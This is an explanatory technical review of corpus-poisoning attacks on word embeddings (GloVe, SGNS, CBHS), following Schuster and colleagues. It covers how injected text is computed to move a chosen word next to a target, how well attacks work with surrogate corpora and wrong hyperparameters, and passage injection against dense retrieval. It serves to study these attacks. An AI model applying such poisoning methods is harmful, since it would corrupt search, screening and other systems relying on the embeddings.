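Schuster and colleagues compare whole rows for two reasons. First, a word's contribution to GloVe's training objective depends only on its own row of counts and bias terms, so two words with identical rows should receive very similar vectors even if they never appear near each other in the text. Second, if the dot products reproduced M perfectly, a fixed linear transformation would turn each word vector into the word's row of M. These arguments make the second-order expression plausible but don't prove that it predicts the cosine.

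### Why earlier formulas were not enough

Schuster et al. discuss earlier formulas by Arora et al., Hashimoto et al., and Ethayarajh et al. All three predict how close two words' vectors are from the logarithm of the words' cooccurrence count, minus an adjustment for each word. Schuster et al. found none of these formulas usable for an attack.

The assumptions behind these results are part of the problem. Arora and Hashimoto assume that a random walk through a space of word vectors produces the text. If it did, GloVe and SGNS would almost certainly find such vectors, but real text may not arise that way. Ethayarajh's formula holds only within a set of word pairs that appear in related contexts, and it is unclear whether it extends to a whole vocabulary.

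The formulas also leave out second-order proximity, so they give a poor prediction for pairs such as "horrible" and "terrible".

An attacker who deliberately changes word counts needs a formula that still predicts correctly afterwards. Some of the earlier work supported its formulas by showing that they correlate with closeness in trained embeddings, which doesn't establish this. Two words from the same field, such as "violin" and "cello", may occur together often and also have similar neighbours. Their joint count then correlates with their closeness even if the similar neighbours account for most of that closeness, so adding text that raises only the joint count might do little to bring the words closer.

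### How well the expressions track trained embeddings

Schuster and colleagues ran their own correlation tests before trying any attack. They drew 500 source words and 500 target words at random from the 50,000 most common words in Wikipedia, giving 250,000 pairs, and compared each expression with each pair's cosine in a trained embedding. Besides BIAS and SPPMI, they tried plain logarithms of the counts, with no adjustment for common words.

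| Embedding | Matrix | First-order | Second-order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | BIAS | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| GloVe | SPPMI | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GloVe | Log counts | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| SGNS | BIAS | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SGNS | SPPMI | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| SGNS | Log counts | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

GloVe embeddings correlate best with the combined expression and SGNS embeddings with the second-order expression, as expected in theory from how each algorithm forms its final vectors.

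The researchers also compared the expressions with GloVe's word and context vectors separately. The first-order expression correlated at 0.50 with the cosine between one word's word vector and the other's context vector, but only at 0.40 with the cosine between the two word vectors. This fits the conjecture that word–context products reflect how often words occur together. The second-order expression correlated at 0.49 and 0.51 respectively, a difference too small to conclude much from.

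Even the best correlation, 0.56, is moderate. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, the expression accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in closeness between pairs. An attacker can still succeed with such a rough expression because the aim is to move one word a very long way, where small errors matter less.

### Choosing the counts and writing the text

The search for count changes is greedy. It starts with no changes, and at each step it tries raising the source word's count with each word in the vocabulary by various amounts, then picks the option that most improves the predicted score relative to the amount of text it adds. It stops at the size limit or, for a rank goal, when the prediction is high enough. Schuster and colleagues store intermediate results to evaluate each option quickly, and the search took 3.5 minutes on average for a limit of 1,250 against GloVe.

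More common optimisation methods make many tiny adjustments in the direction that improves the score. They worked badly here because of the zeros in M. In the example above, a very common word with a total count of 131,072 would occur near "zorvex" twice by chance, so its SPPMI stays at 0 until the count passes 2. A tiny adjustment from 0 doesn't change the score, so these methods cannot detect that a larger one would improve it. The greedy search avoids this problem because it also tries larger steps.

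A problem is submodular if each addition raises the score by less as more is added. If additions also never lower the score, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score. This attack isn't strictly submodular, because with the very common word the first two cooccurrences gain nothing and the third gains something. Schuster and colleagues observe that gains usually shrink as counts rise, so a greedy search is a sensible choice, but its result isn't guaranteed. Even if the guarantee held, it would apply to the predicted score and not to the word's position after retraining.

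A separate program then turns the count changes into text. To bring the source word and a positive word together, it repeats a sequence that contains only those two words. For all other count changes, it writes sequences with the source word and ten other words, and distributes those words so that each count is close to its planned value. The size of the change set is a weighted sum of the count changes, so the search can calculate how much each change adds to that size before any text is written. This stage took under a minute, and the change sets were close to the smallest possible.

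### The test on 100 word pairs

Retraining shows whether the predictions were good enough. For their benchmark, Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random word pairs from the 100,000 most common words in a Wikipedia dump of 20 January 2018. They computed a change set for each pair, added all 100 sets to the corpus, and trained the victim's embedding. Each set was limited to 1,250 sequences, so they added up to 125,000 in total. The attacker had the full corpus and knew the victim's algorithm and hyperparameters.

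| Algorithm | Limit per pair | Median rank before | Median rank after | Average rise in cosine | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 0.64 | 72 |
| SGNS | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 0.50 | 35 |
| SGNS | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 0.56 | 49 |
| CBHS | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 0.45 | 25 |
| CBHS | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 0.55 | 35 |

No source word was among its target's ten nearest neighbours before the attack. The method moved words a long way under all three algorithms, including CBHS, for which nobody had shown that training fits a matrix of this kind. How useful the movement is to an attacker depends on the downstream system. A rank of 204 puts a word closer to the target than 99.9 per cent of a 400,000-word vocabulary, but a search engine that adds five neighbours to each query would still not add it. At the lower limit, 65 of the 100 SGNS attacks and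 75 of the CBHS attacks left the source word outside the target's top ten.

The words in this test were fairly common, and common words take more text to move. Schuster and colleagues therefore expect attacks on real systems to need smaller change sets, as the made-up words in their résumé experiment did.

They also repeated the test with different expressions, keeping the limit at 1,250:

| Victim | Expression | Matrix | Median rank | Pairs in the top ten |
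|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | First-order | Either | 3 | 61 |
| GloVe | Second-order | BIAS | 4 | 63 |
| GloVe | Combined | BIAS | 2 | 72 |
| SGNS | First-order | Either | 1,079 | 7 |
| SGNS | Second-order | BIAS | 37 | 35 |
| SGNS | Combined | BIAS | 69 | 30 |
| SGNS | Second-order | SPPMI | 226 | 15 |
| SGNS | Combined | SPPMI | 264 | 17 |

The SGNS results support the warning about correlation. Computing the second-order expression from BIAS instead of SPPMI brought more than twice as many words into the top ten, even though the correlation with SGNS closeness was lower (0.29 compared with 0.47). Schuster and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Their best attack on SGNS therefore used bias terms from a GloVe embedding.

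A first-order attacker with one positive word and no negative words repeats the source and target words together up to the limit, so the added text is the same whatever the corpus contains. Against GloVe, this brought 61 of the 100 words into the top ten, compared with 72 for the combined expression. An attacker who can add a fixed number of sequences can therefore get most of the effect against GloVe without knowing the corpus's word counts. The counts are useful mainly for working out in advance how many sequences will be enough. Against SGNS, repeating the pair worked for only 7 words, while the second-order expression, which needs counts, worked for 35.

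## A surrogate corpus in place of the victim's text

An attacker never has the exact text the victim will train on, because the victim collects it after the attacker has added to it, and other people keep writing in the meantime. The attacker has to plan with a surrogate corpus, which is other text that resembles the victim's, such as a sample of the same source, an older snapshot of it, or text from somewhere else.

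The attacker needs to learn from the surrogate which words occur near the source and target words, how often they do, and how common each word is overall. An attack that uses BIAS also needs GloVe's bias terms, which the attacker gets by training an embedding on the surrogate. The proportions matter more than the absolute counts. If "warm" makes up 3 per cent of the words near "bread" in all of Wikipedia, it should make up about 3 per cent in a random tenth of the articles.

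### Why the amount of text cancels out

Suppose a sample is perfectly representative, so that every cooccurrence count is a fraction c of its value in the full corpus. The row totals C(u) and C(v) and the grand total Z are sums of counts, so they shrink by the same factor. The ratio inside the PMI is then

[c × C(u,v)] × [c × Z] / ([c × C(u)] × [c × C(v)]) = C(u,v) × Z / [C(u) × C(v)]

The two factors of c in the numerator cancel the two in the denominator. SPPMI also subtracts log k, which doesn't depend on the corpus, so every SPPMI value stays the same.

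In the earlier example, "zorvex" and "bread" had a joint count of 2, totals of 16 and 2,048, and Z = 1,048,576, which gave a ratio of 64 and a cell of 6. A perfect 10 per cent sample would have a joint count of 0.2, totals of 1.6 and 204.8, and Z = 104,857.6, which again gives a ratio of 64.

All three predictions of closeness therefore also stay the same. The second-order expression uses only the cells of the table. The first-order expression also divides by N(u,v), which depends on Z/C(u) and Z/C(v), and c cancels in both ratios.

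### What GloVe's bias terms must do

BIAS subtracts the bias terms from log C(u,v). It contains no row totals and no Z, so the effect of corpus size does not cancel automatically. In a 10 per cent sample, log C(u,v) falls by log 10, or about 2.3 in natural logarithms, for every pair. BIAS stays the same only if b(u) + b′(v) also falls by 2.3 for every pair, for example if each bias term falls by 1.15.

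The condition holds if each bias term follows log C(u) − ½ log Z, up to a constant, because the change in −½ log Z then offsets half of the fall in log C(u). Following word frequency alone isn't enough. If b(u) and b′(v) were exactly log C(u) and log C(v), their sum would fall by 4.6, and every positive cell would rise by 2.3.

GloVe's training tends to produce the right shift. If each bias term falls by 1.15, the old word and context vectors fit the smaller table exactly as well as they fit the larger one.

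The weighting function makes this only approximate. With the standard cutoff of 100, a count of 1,000 keeps its full weight when it shrinks to 100, but the weight of a count of 10 drops from 0.18 to 0.03 when it shrinks to 1. Rare pairs therefore influence the result less. Lowering the cutoff to 10 would restore the original weights. Training could also put part of the shift into the vectors instead of the bias terms, since it fits only the sum of the two.

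A made-up source word has no bias term before the attack, so Schuster and colleagues estimate one by averaging those of existing words with the same cooccurrence counts. For existing words, they keep the bias terms from the original embedding and assume that the additions hardly change them. When they retrained on the full poisoned Wikipedia, the BIAS predictions stayed close to these estimates. They didn't report a similar comparison between bias terms from a sample and those from the full corpus, so the evidence that a sample's bias terms are good enough is the success of the attacks.

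### Why the attacker solves a tenth of the problem

In the tests with a tenth of Wikipedia, Schuster and colleagues also cut the search's size limit to a tenth, from 1,250 to 125. They multiplied the resulting count changes by ten before turning them into text.

Suppose the source word occurs near "fresh" 30 times in the full corpus and 3 times in the sample. If the search adds 5 co-occurrences to the sample, the count rises from 3 to 8. Adding ten times as many to the full corpus raises its count from 30 to 80. Both counts grow by a factor of about 2.7, so their logarithms rise by the same amount. If all the other changes scale in the same way, the poisoned sample is a scaled-down copy of the poisoned corpus and gives the same predictions.

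Without the scaling, the plan would fail, because adding only 5 to the full count of 30 would raise it by a factor of 1.2. If the search instead had the full limit on the small sample, it might add 50 to the count of 3 and predict the effect of an 18-fold increase, but the same 50 would raise the full count by a factor of only 2.7.

Multiplying the plan by ten also brings the size of the change set back to about 1,250. The attacker could instead multiply all the sample's counts by ten, adjust the bias terms to match, and search with the full limit, but the search would take longer. Multiplying the plan gives a coarser result, because the smallest step in the search, 0.2, becomes 2 in the final plan.

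The attacker must also know how large the sample is compared with the victim's corpus, which is easy to work out if both come from the same public source. The relative size matters more for a rank goal, where the search determines how many sequences are enough, so an attacker who underestimated the size of the victim's corpus would add too few. Schuster and colleagues used only fixed limits in their tests with surrogates.

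### What a sample misses

Real samples contain random errors. If each cooccurrence independently has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, the number in the sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A count of 200 becomes about 20, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5, or 22 per cent of the mean. A count of 10 becomes about 1, and the chance that the pair is missing from the sample is about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent.

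| Count in the full corpus | Expected count in a 10% sample | Standard deviation, as a share of the expected count | Chance that the pair is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 22% | practically 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 224% | 82% |

Logarithms make the errors in large counts fairly harmless. In base 2, a count that is 22 per cent too high adds only 0.29 to a cell, and the positive cells in the "zorvex" example ranged from 3 to 6. A missing pair does more damage because its cell drops to 0.

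Some rare pairs will look more important in the sample than they are. Two words that occur together once in the full corpus have about a 10 per cent chance of occurring together in the sample. When they do, their count is ten times what it should be for a sample of that size, which raises the PMI by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 if the totals are roughly in proportion. The search selects for large predicted gains, so it will probably pick some of these accidental pairs and use up part of the size limit on words that don't typically occur near the target.

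Actual errors are larger than the table indicates, because an article tends to repeat the same combinations of words. Suppose all 200 cooccurrences of a pair come from ten articles with 20 each. A sample of a tenth of the articles will contain one of these ten on average. By the same Poisson calculation, it has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, so a count of 200 is as unreliable as a count of 10 was before.

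*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes the same effect for methods that repeatedly resample documents and retrain. A word that is extremely common in only a few documents can have a very uncertain embedding, because many resamples leave out most of those documents. The embedding of a rare word can be less uncertain if many documents use the word in the same way. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, also found more variation when they resampled whole documents rather than single sentences.

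### Tests with a tenth of Wikipedia

Schuster and colleagues repeated the benchmark on 100 word pairs, giving the attacker only a random 10 per cent of Wikipedia's articles. The victim trained on all of Wikipedia plus the attacker's sequences. Both used the same GloVe settings.

| Attacker's text | Expression | Median rank | Average rise in cosine | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedia | Combined | 2 | 0.64 | 72 |
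| 10% sample | Combined | 2 | 0.64 | 79 |
| Full Wikipedia | Second-order | 4 | 0.58 | 63 |
| 10% sample | Second-order | 7 | 0.55 | 57 |

With the combined expression, the attacker with less text succeeded 7 percentage points more often, but that gap could easily be chance. For two independent sets of 100 attacks with success rates like these, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. With the second-order expression, the attacker with the full corpus did better by 6 points. Together, the results suggest that using the sample instead of the full corpus reduced the attacker's success little or not at all.

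The second-order results are a better test of the sample than the combined results, because the second-order attacker relies on the sample's counts to choose which words to place near the source word. The combined attack gets part of its effect from repeating the source and target words together, which needs no corpus.

Using a sample also makes the attack about ten times faster, according to Schuster and colleagues, because the attacker trains an embedding on less text and searches for a smaller change. They suggest that an attacker might prefer a sample even with access to the full corpus.

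The test favoured the attacker. The sample and the victim's text came from the same Wikipedia dump, so they had the same date, style and mix of subjects. The word pairs came from the 100,000 most common words, which a tenth of Wikipedia covers well. A word that occurs only ten times in the full corpus may not appear in the sample.

All the tests with matching settings used GloVe. Schuster and colleagues didn't test an attacker who used SGNS on a sample against a victim who used SGNS on the full corpus. That would have been a harder case, because an attack on SGNS depends more on the counts.

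### A victim who also trains on web pages

In a second test, the victim trained GloVe on a mixture of Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while the attacker analysed only a sample of Wikipedia. The source words had a median rank of 2, and 68 of the 100 reached the top ten. The attacker used only the second-order expression, so this result doesn't come from repeating the source and target words together.

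To keep the experiment manageable, Schuster and colleagues mixed random samples of similar size from the two sources. The mixture was about a fifth the size of Wikipedia, so they reduced the limit proportionally, to 250 sequences per pair.

The arithmetic of PMI helps explain why the attack still worked. Suppose a corpus is half Wikipedia and half web text, and "warm" and "bread" are equally common in both halves but occur together only in the Wikipedia half. Adding the web half doubles C(u), C(v) and Z but leaves C(u,v) unchanged. This halves the ratio inside the PMI, so a base-2 PMI of 6 falls to 5, which is still a strong association.

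The web half may also give "bread" neighbours that the attacker doesn't know about. In an extreme case, the row for "bread" would consist of two equally long parts with no words in common, one from each source. A source word that matched the Wikipedia part perfectly would then have a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the whole row, so much of the predicted closeness would remain. If the victim used no Wikipedia text at all, the cosine could be near 0.

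The 68 is hard to compare with the other results. No attacker in the test knew the whole mixture, so the test doesn't show how much not knowing half of it weakened the attack. The closest comparison is the second-order attacker with full knowledge of Wikipedia, who got 63, but the victim in that test trained on a different and much larger corpus. It is also unclear from the description whether the Wikipedia half of the mixture was the same sample the attacker had analysed. If it was, the attacker had seen about half of the victim's text word for word.

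In one of the two Stanford corpora from 2024, only about a quarter of the text came from Wikipedia and the rest from newswire. The test with equal halves doesn't show how well an attack planned on Wikipedia alone would work on such a mixture.

### Older snapshots

Every attacker works with text older than the victim's. In the tests above, however, the attacker's and victim's Wikipedia text came from the same source and, for the 10 per cent sample, from the same dump. The closest evidence on the effect of time comes from research on embedding stability, which measures how much embeddings change when the training text or training run changes.

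Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on two complete Wikipedia dumps from about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion tokens. They trained the same downstream programs on each set of vectors, including one that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and counted how many predictions differed. They report that up to 15 per cent of predictions in such classification can change when the embedding's training text grows by 1 per cent.

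Much of the instability that seems bad for an attacker with an old snapshot has little to do with the text. Leszczynski and colleagues also kept the vectors fixed and changed only the order of the downstream program's training examples. For vectors from CBOW, a word2vec algorithm closely related to CBHS, this changed 9.0 per cent of the predictions on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Moving from one Wikipedia dump to the other changed 6.6 per cent. Across four tasks and two embedding algorithms, the new dump had the larger effect in four of the eight cases, and the new order did in the other four.

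These comparisons used uncompressed vectors of 400 numbers. Shorter vectors, or vectors stored with less precision, were usually less stable. Other experiments in the paper included GloVe, but it was not one of the two algorithms compared here.

A year of edits to Wikipedia therefore seems to matter about as much as reshuffling the training examples, so a year-old snapshot looks like a reasonable surrogate for established words. This evidence is indirect, though. A poisoning attack depends on the neighbours of one particular word, whereas the sentiment program averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so a large change in one word's neighbours might hardly affect its results.

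An older snapshot doesn't help with new words. An attacker who wanted to move a word next to "covid" couldn't use a Wikipedia dump from 2018 to find context words that would place it there. The problem affects targets more than sources, because a made-up source word has no earlier counts to look up.

### Text from other sources

Embeddings trained on different kinds of text can give the same word quite different nearest neighbours. Antoniak and Mimno trained GloVe on sports articles from the *New York Times*, posts from Reddit's AskScience forum and decisions of a US federal appeals court, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of "marijuana" in each embedding. The lists included "steroid", "testing" and "suspensions" for the sports articles, "tobacco" and "caffeine" for the Reddit posts, and "heroin", "kilograms" and "possession" for the court decisions.

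*Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) defines a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. The stability of "marijuana" is 10 per cent for any two of the three corpora. The sports and Reddit lists share only "smoking", the sports and court lists only "cocaine", and the Reddit and court lists only "drugs".

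The example is one word, chosen to illustrate a talk, and the corpora were small. The sports articles contained about 6 million words, compared with some 450 million in a tenth of Wikipedia. In corpora of this size, a word's neighbours can change a lot even when the source stays the same. To measure this, Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 embeddings for each combination of six corpora, four algorithms and three treatments of the documents. They kept the documents unchanged, shuffled them, or drew a new random sample of the same number, with repeats allowed.

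Shuffling added little to the variation the algorithms already produced, but changing which documents were included added much more. In decisions from a second appeals court, the nearest neighbours of "abortion" were mainly about dates, viability and surgery in one run, and about jails, visits and pain in another. Using only 20 per cent of a corpus made the similarities vary more.

Other studies support this. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* cites an earlier finding that embeddings are less stable across subject areas than within one. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) describes work by Tan and colleagues, who mapped one embedding onto another and found that people use words differently on Twitter and in Wikipedia. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*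 (2022) reports that larger corpora give more stable embeddings. This would help an attacker who has hundreds of millions of words from the right source, but more text from the wrong source would only make the attacker's estimate of the wrong neighbours more precise.

None of these studies carried out a poisoning attack, and changes in neighbour lists probably overstate the difficulty for an attacker. A list of the ten nearest neighbours can change completely when many words are almost equally close to the target. The second-order attack needs only enough of the words that typically surround the target, not its exact neighbours.

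If the surrogate is poor, an attacker who targets GloVe can still repeat the source and target words together. This repetition mostly failed against SGNS, so a poor surrogate should weaken an attack on SGNS more. However, Schuster and colleagues didn't test surrogate text from an entirely different source against either algorithm.

Private text is probably the hardest case. If a hospital trains word vectors on its own patient notes, "discharge" would occur near "patient" and "home", while in Wikipedia it may often occur near "battery" and "electric". An attacker who planned with Wikipedia would choose the wrong words to place around the source word. If the hospital added its notes to a much larger public corpus, the public text would still supply most of the counts for common words, but not for terms that occur mainly in the notes.

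The attacker would also find it hard to tell how good the surrogate was. According to *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*, comparing word frequencies has consistently measured the similarity of two corpora better than comparing models trained on them. Anyone with some of the victim's text could easily make this comparison, but an outsider has no patient notes to compare with the surrogate.

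## Knowledge of the embedding algorithm and its hyperparameters

An attacker may assume the right algorithm but the wrong hyperparameters, or may assume the wrong algorithm. In tests by Schuster and colleagues, assuming the wrong hyperparameters made the attack only slightly less effective. When the attacker assumed the wrong algorithm, the attack still moved words a long way, but most of them did not become one of the target's ten nearest neighbours.

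### What each setting affects

Schuster and colleagues ran GloVe in two configurations. The "paper" configuration uses the hyperparameters from the original GloVe article and suits large corpora such as Wikipedia. The "tutorial" configuration uses those from an online tutorial for Flair, a language-processing library, and suits very small datasets.

| Setting | "Paper" | "Tutorial" | Where it enters the attacker's calculation |
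|---|---|---|---|
| Window size | 10 | 15 | Every cooccurrence count |
| Minimum word count | 0 | 5 | Which words have a row and column in the table |
| Maximum vocabulary size | 400,000 | No limit | Which words have a row and column in the table |
| Count cutoff | 100 | 10 | The bias terms |
| Vector dimension | 100 | 50 | Only the embedding the attacker trains beforehand |
| Epochs | 50 | 15 | Only the embedding the attacker trains beforehand |

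The formulas for predicted closeness do not include the vector dimension or the number of epochs. These settings matter only because the attacker takes GloVe's bias terms from a trained embedding and, for a rank goal, also looks up the target's existing neighbours in that embedding.

The window size affects all the counts, but mostly those from text already in the corpus. GloVe counts a word d places away as 1/d regardless of window size, so the window only determines where counting stops. The attacker's sequences have at most five words on each side of the source word, so any window of 5 or more covers them completely. They therefore add the same amount to the source word's counts under the "paper" and "tutorial" settings.

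A narrow window would be a bigger problem for the attacker. With a window of 2, only four of the ten surrounding words would count, and their combined weight would be 3.0, compared with 4.57 for all ten. Schuster and colleagues did not test a victim with such a window.

A made-up word gets a vector only if it meets the minimum word count and fits within the vocabulary limit, which is easy in practice. The made-up words in the résumé experiment got vectors despite a 400,000-word limit, some with only a few hundred occurrences in all of Wikipedia.

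The number k of negative examples is the one other SGNS setting that enters the formulas directly. SPPMI subtracts log k from every cell, then sets negative values to 0. In the "zorvex" example, which used k = 1, the cells for "warm" and "old" were 6 and 3. With k = 5 they would fall to 3.68 and 0.68, and a cell of 2 would become 0. An attacker who assumed too small a k would therefore use sequences on context words that don't help. BIAS doesn't contain k, so an attacker who uses it avoids this problem.

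### The right algorithm with the wrong settings

Schuster and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the victim's settings. The attacker used the "tutorial" configuration on a 10 per cent sample of Wikipedia, while the victim used the "paper" configuration on the full text. The word pairs and the limit of 1,250 sequences were the same as in the main benchmark.

| Attacker's settings | Expression | Median rank | Average rise in cosine | Pairs in the top ten |
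|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paper" (matching) | Combined | 2 | 0.64 | 79 |
| "Tutorial" | Combined | 2 | 0.63 | 75 |
| "Paper" (matching) | Second-order | 7 | 0.55 | 57 |
| "Tutorial" | Second-order | 9 | 0.53 | 52 |

The attacker with the wrong settings did worse with both expressions, by 4 and 5 pairs out of 100. The standard error of such a difference is about 6 or 7 pairs, so the true loss could be zero or somewhat larger than measured.

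This test is fairly demanding because all six settings differed at once, but two of the differences were milder than they look. Both windows were wide enough to cover the attacker's sequences, and the attacker's lower count cutoff happened to suit the smaller corpus. The "tutorial" attacker's counts and cutoff were both about a tenth of the victim's, so it weighted pairs much as the victim did, while the attacker with nominally matching settings gave rare pairs too little weight.

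In a separate test that changed only the vector dimension, the attacker took bias terms from a 100-dimensional GloVe embedding, and the victim trained one with 300 dimensions. The median rank was 1, and 87 of the 100 source words reached the top ten, compared with 72 when the victim also used 100 dimensions. Longer vectors made the victim easier to attack, probably because they can fit the table of counts more closely, as Levy and Goldberg had found for SGNS.

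These tests cover only GloVe. Nobody has published a test on SGNS in which the attacker knew the algorithm but had the wrong window or k.

### The wrong algorithm

Schuster and colleagues also tested one attacker who planned for SGNS when the victim used GloVe, and another who planned for GloVe when the victim used SGNS. Both had a 10 per cent sample and used the second-order expression. The table compares their results with those of attackers who knew the algorithm and used the same expression.

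| Attacker planned for | Attacker's text | Victim used | Median rank | Average rise in cosine | Pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 10% sample | GloVe | 7 | 0.55 | 57 |
| SGNS | 10% sample | GloVe | 110 | 0.38 | 11 |
| SGNS, with BIAS | Full Wikipedia | SGNS | 37 | 0.50 | 35 |
| SGNS, with SPPMI | Full Wikipedia | SGNS | 226 | 0.44 | 15 |
| GloVe | 10% sample | SGNS | 152 | 0.44 | 19 |

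Median ranks of 110 and 152 still mean very large moves. But against GloVe, an attacker who planned for the wrong algorithm got only about a fifth as many words into the top ten as one who planned for the right algorithm. Against SGNS, the number fell by almost half, from 35 to 19. Some of the SGNS drop may come from the smaller sample, since no matching SGNS attacker was tested with a sample.

The SGNS results also show that knowing the algorithm is not enough if the attacker picks the wrong matrix. The attacker who used SPPMI, the matrix that theory links to SGNS, had the whole corpus and knew that the victim used SGNS. This attacker got 15 words into the top ten, no better than the one who had planned for GloVe with a tenth of the text.

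The best attack on SGNS used bias terms from GloVe, so even the attacker with full knowledge relied partly on the other algorithm. Knowing that the algorithm was SGNS mainly helped this attacker count cooccurrences the right way.

Schuster and colleagues conclude that their attacks "do not require knowledge of the specific embedding algorithm and its hyperparameters". The GloVe tests support this for the hyperparameters, but whether the attacker needs to know the algorithm depends on the attacker's goal. If a search engine adds the five nearest neighbours of each query word to the query, at least 89 of the 100 attacks planned for SGNS would fail against GloVe. A program that sorts words by their region of the embedding space, such as a named-entity recognizer, might still make the intended mistake, because the words did move towards their targets. No experiment tested a downstream program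 with an attack planned for the wrong algorithm.

The figure of 11 may also overstate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the algorithm. Both attackers in the algorithm tests used only the second-order expression, so they never repeated the source and target words together. That repetition needs no counts and works well against GloVe, so an attacker who planned for SGNS but used the combined expression might lose less, though Schuster and colleagues didn't test this.

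### Why part of the effect carries over

The algorithms learn from much the same numbers. In *To Know by the Company Words Keep and What Else Lies in the Vicinity* (2022), a theorem covers a further version of word2vec, which uses a softmax, a function that gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of appearing near u. This table shows the value that each algorithm tries to give the dot product w(u) · c(v):

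| Algorithm | Value it fits |
|---|---|
| GloVe | log C(u,v) − b(u) − b′(v) |
| SGNS | log C(u,v) − log C(u) − log C(v) + log Z − log k |
| Word2vec with softmax | log C(u,v) − log C(u) |

All three start from the logarithm of the cooccurrence count and differ in how they adjust for common words. If an attacker multiplies the source word's cooccurrence count with "warm" by eight, log C(u,v) rises by the same amount in every row of the table. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) cites earlier work that similarly describes word2vec and GloVe as relatives of older PMI methods with new hyperparameters or weights.

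CBHS, which predicts a word from several context words at once, is a harder case. According to *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), such a model doesn't fit a matrix, because each probability it learns involves more than two words. The attack on CBHS still used BIAS and brought 25 of 100 words into the top ten, with 1,250 sequences per word. In effect this was another transfer from GloVe, and the result lies between the 19 and 35 words for SGNS.

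Recent theory helps explain why the settings matter so little. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is feminine or royal. In this model, each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, independently of the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI table has at most d + 1 independent directions. With 8 attributes, there are 256 possible words, but 9 numbers per word are enough to reproduce the table exactly.

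Korchinski and colleagues multiplied the cooccurrence probabilities by random factors and removed most of the words from the vocabulary. Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" still emerged in the vectors. Changing the window size or minimum count also disturbs the cooccurrence table in many small ways, so the main directions should survive that too. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the random factors were independent of each other, while a wider window shifts the counts systematically.

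A second theory covers the dimension and the number of epochs. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) replaced word2vec's training objective with a simpler approximation that behaves very similarly, which let them calculate the final vectors from the corpus statistics and the hyperparameters alone. In their solution, training adds one group of directions after another until the vectors' dimension allows no more. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, they found that each of the leading groups corresponds to a topic. A model with shorter vectors or fewer epochs would thus learn the same leading directions and miss some of the later ones.

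This may explain why an attack planned for the wrong algorithm gets a word close to its target but not next to it. Slightly wrong counts might be enough to put the word in the right topic, while its exact neighbours depend on finer distinctions. This is a guess, since neither theory deals with poisoned text.

### Where the rest of the effect is lost

Repeating the source and target words together works against GloVe but mostly fails against SGNS, because GloVe adds the context vectors into its final embeddings and SGNS discards them.

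This difference doesn't explain the fall from 57 to 11 against GloVe, though, because both attackers used the second-order expression against the same kind of victim. They computed it from different tables, and there are two likely reasons why the SGNS attacker's table was worse.

Schuster and colleagues don't state which matrix this attacker used. If it was SPPMI, the attacker based the plan on a matrix that tracks closeness in GloVe less well than BIAS does.

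The other is the way the algorithms count. SGNS had a window of 5 and GloVe a window of 10, so words six to ten places apart count in GloVe and not in SGNS. Within five places, the weights also differ:

| Distance from the source word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| SGNS, window of 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

GloVe therefore gives words two to four places from the source word less weight than a plan made for SGNS assumes. The logarithm reduces this error, but the error affects many of the context words in the plan. No test measured the effect of the counting rule separately from that of the matrix.

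### A contrast with dense retrieval

Attacks on dense retrieval depend far more on the exact model. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn queries and passages into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An attacker adds passages to the collection without changing the network.

Li and colleagues built such passages with a method called HotFlip. It starts with a 50-token passage and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the passage more similar to a set of queries. It finds promising replacements using the network's gradient, which shows how small changes in the input would change the similarity. They made 10 or 50 passages for each of seven retrieval models and added them to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The attack succeeded on a query if at least one added passage appeared in the top 20 results.

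An attack using ten passages made for the model Contriever succeeded against that model for about 97 per cent of queries. When Li and colleagues tried passages made for one model on another, most success rates were 0.0 per cent. They suspect that the passages rely too heavily on the original model's gradient, and that the models represent tokens differently.

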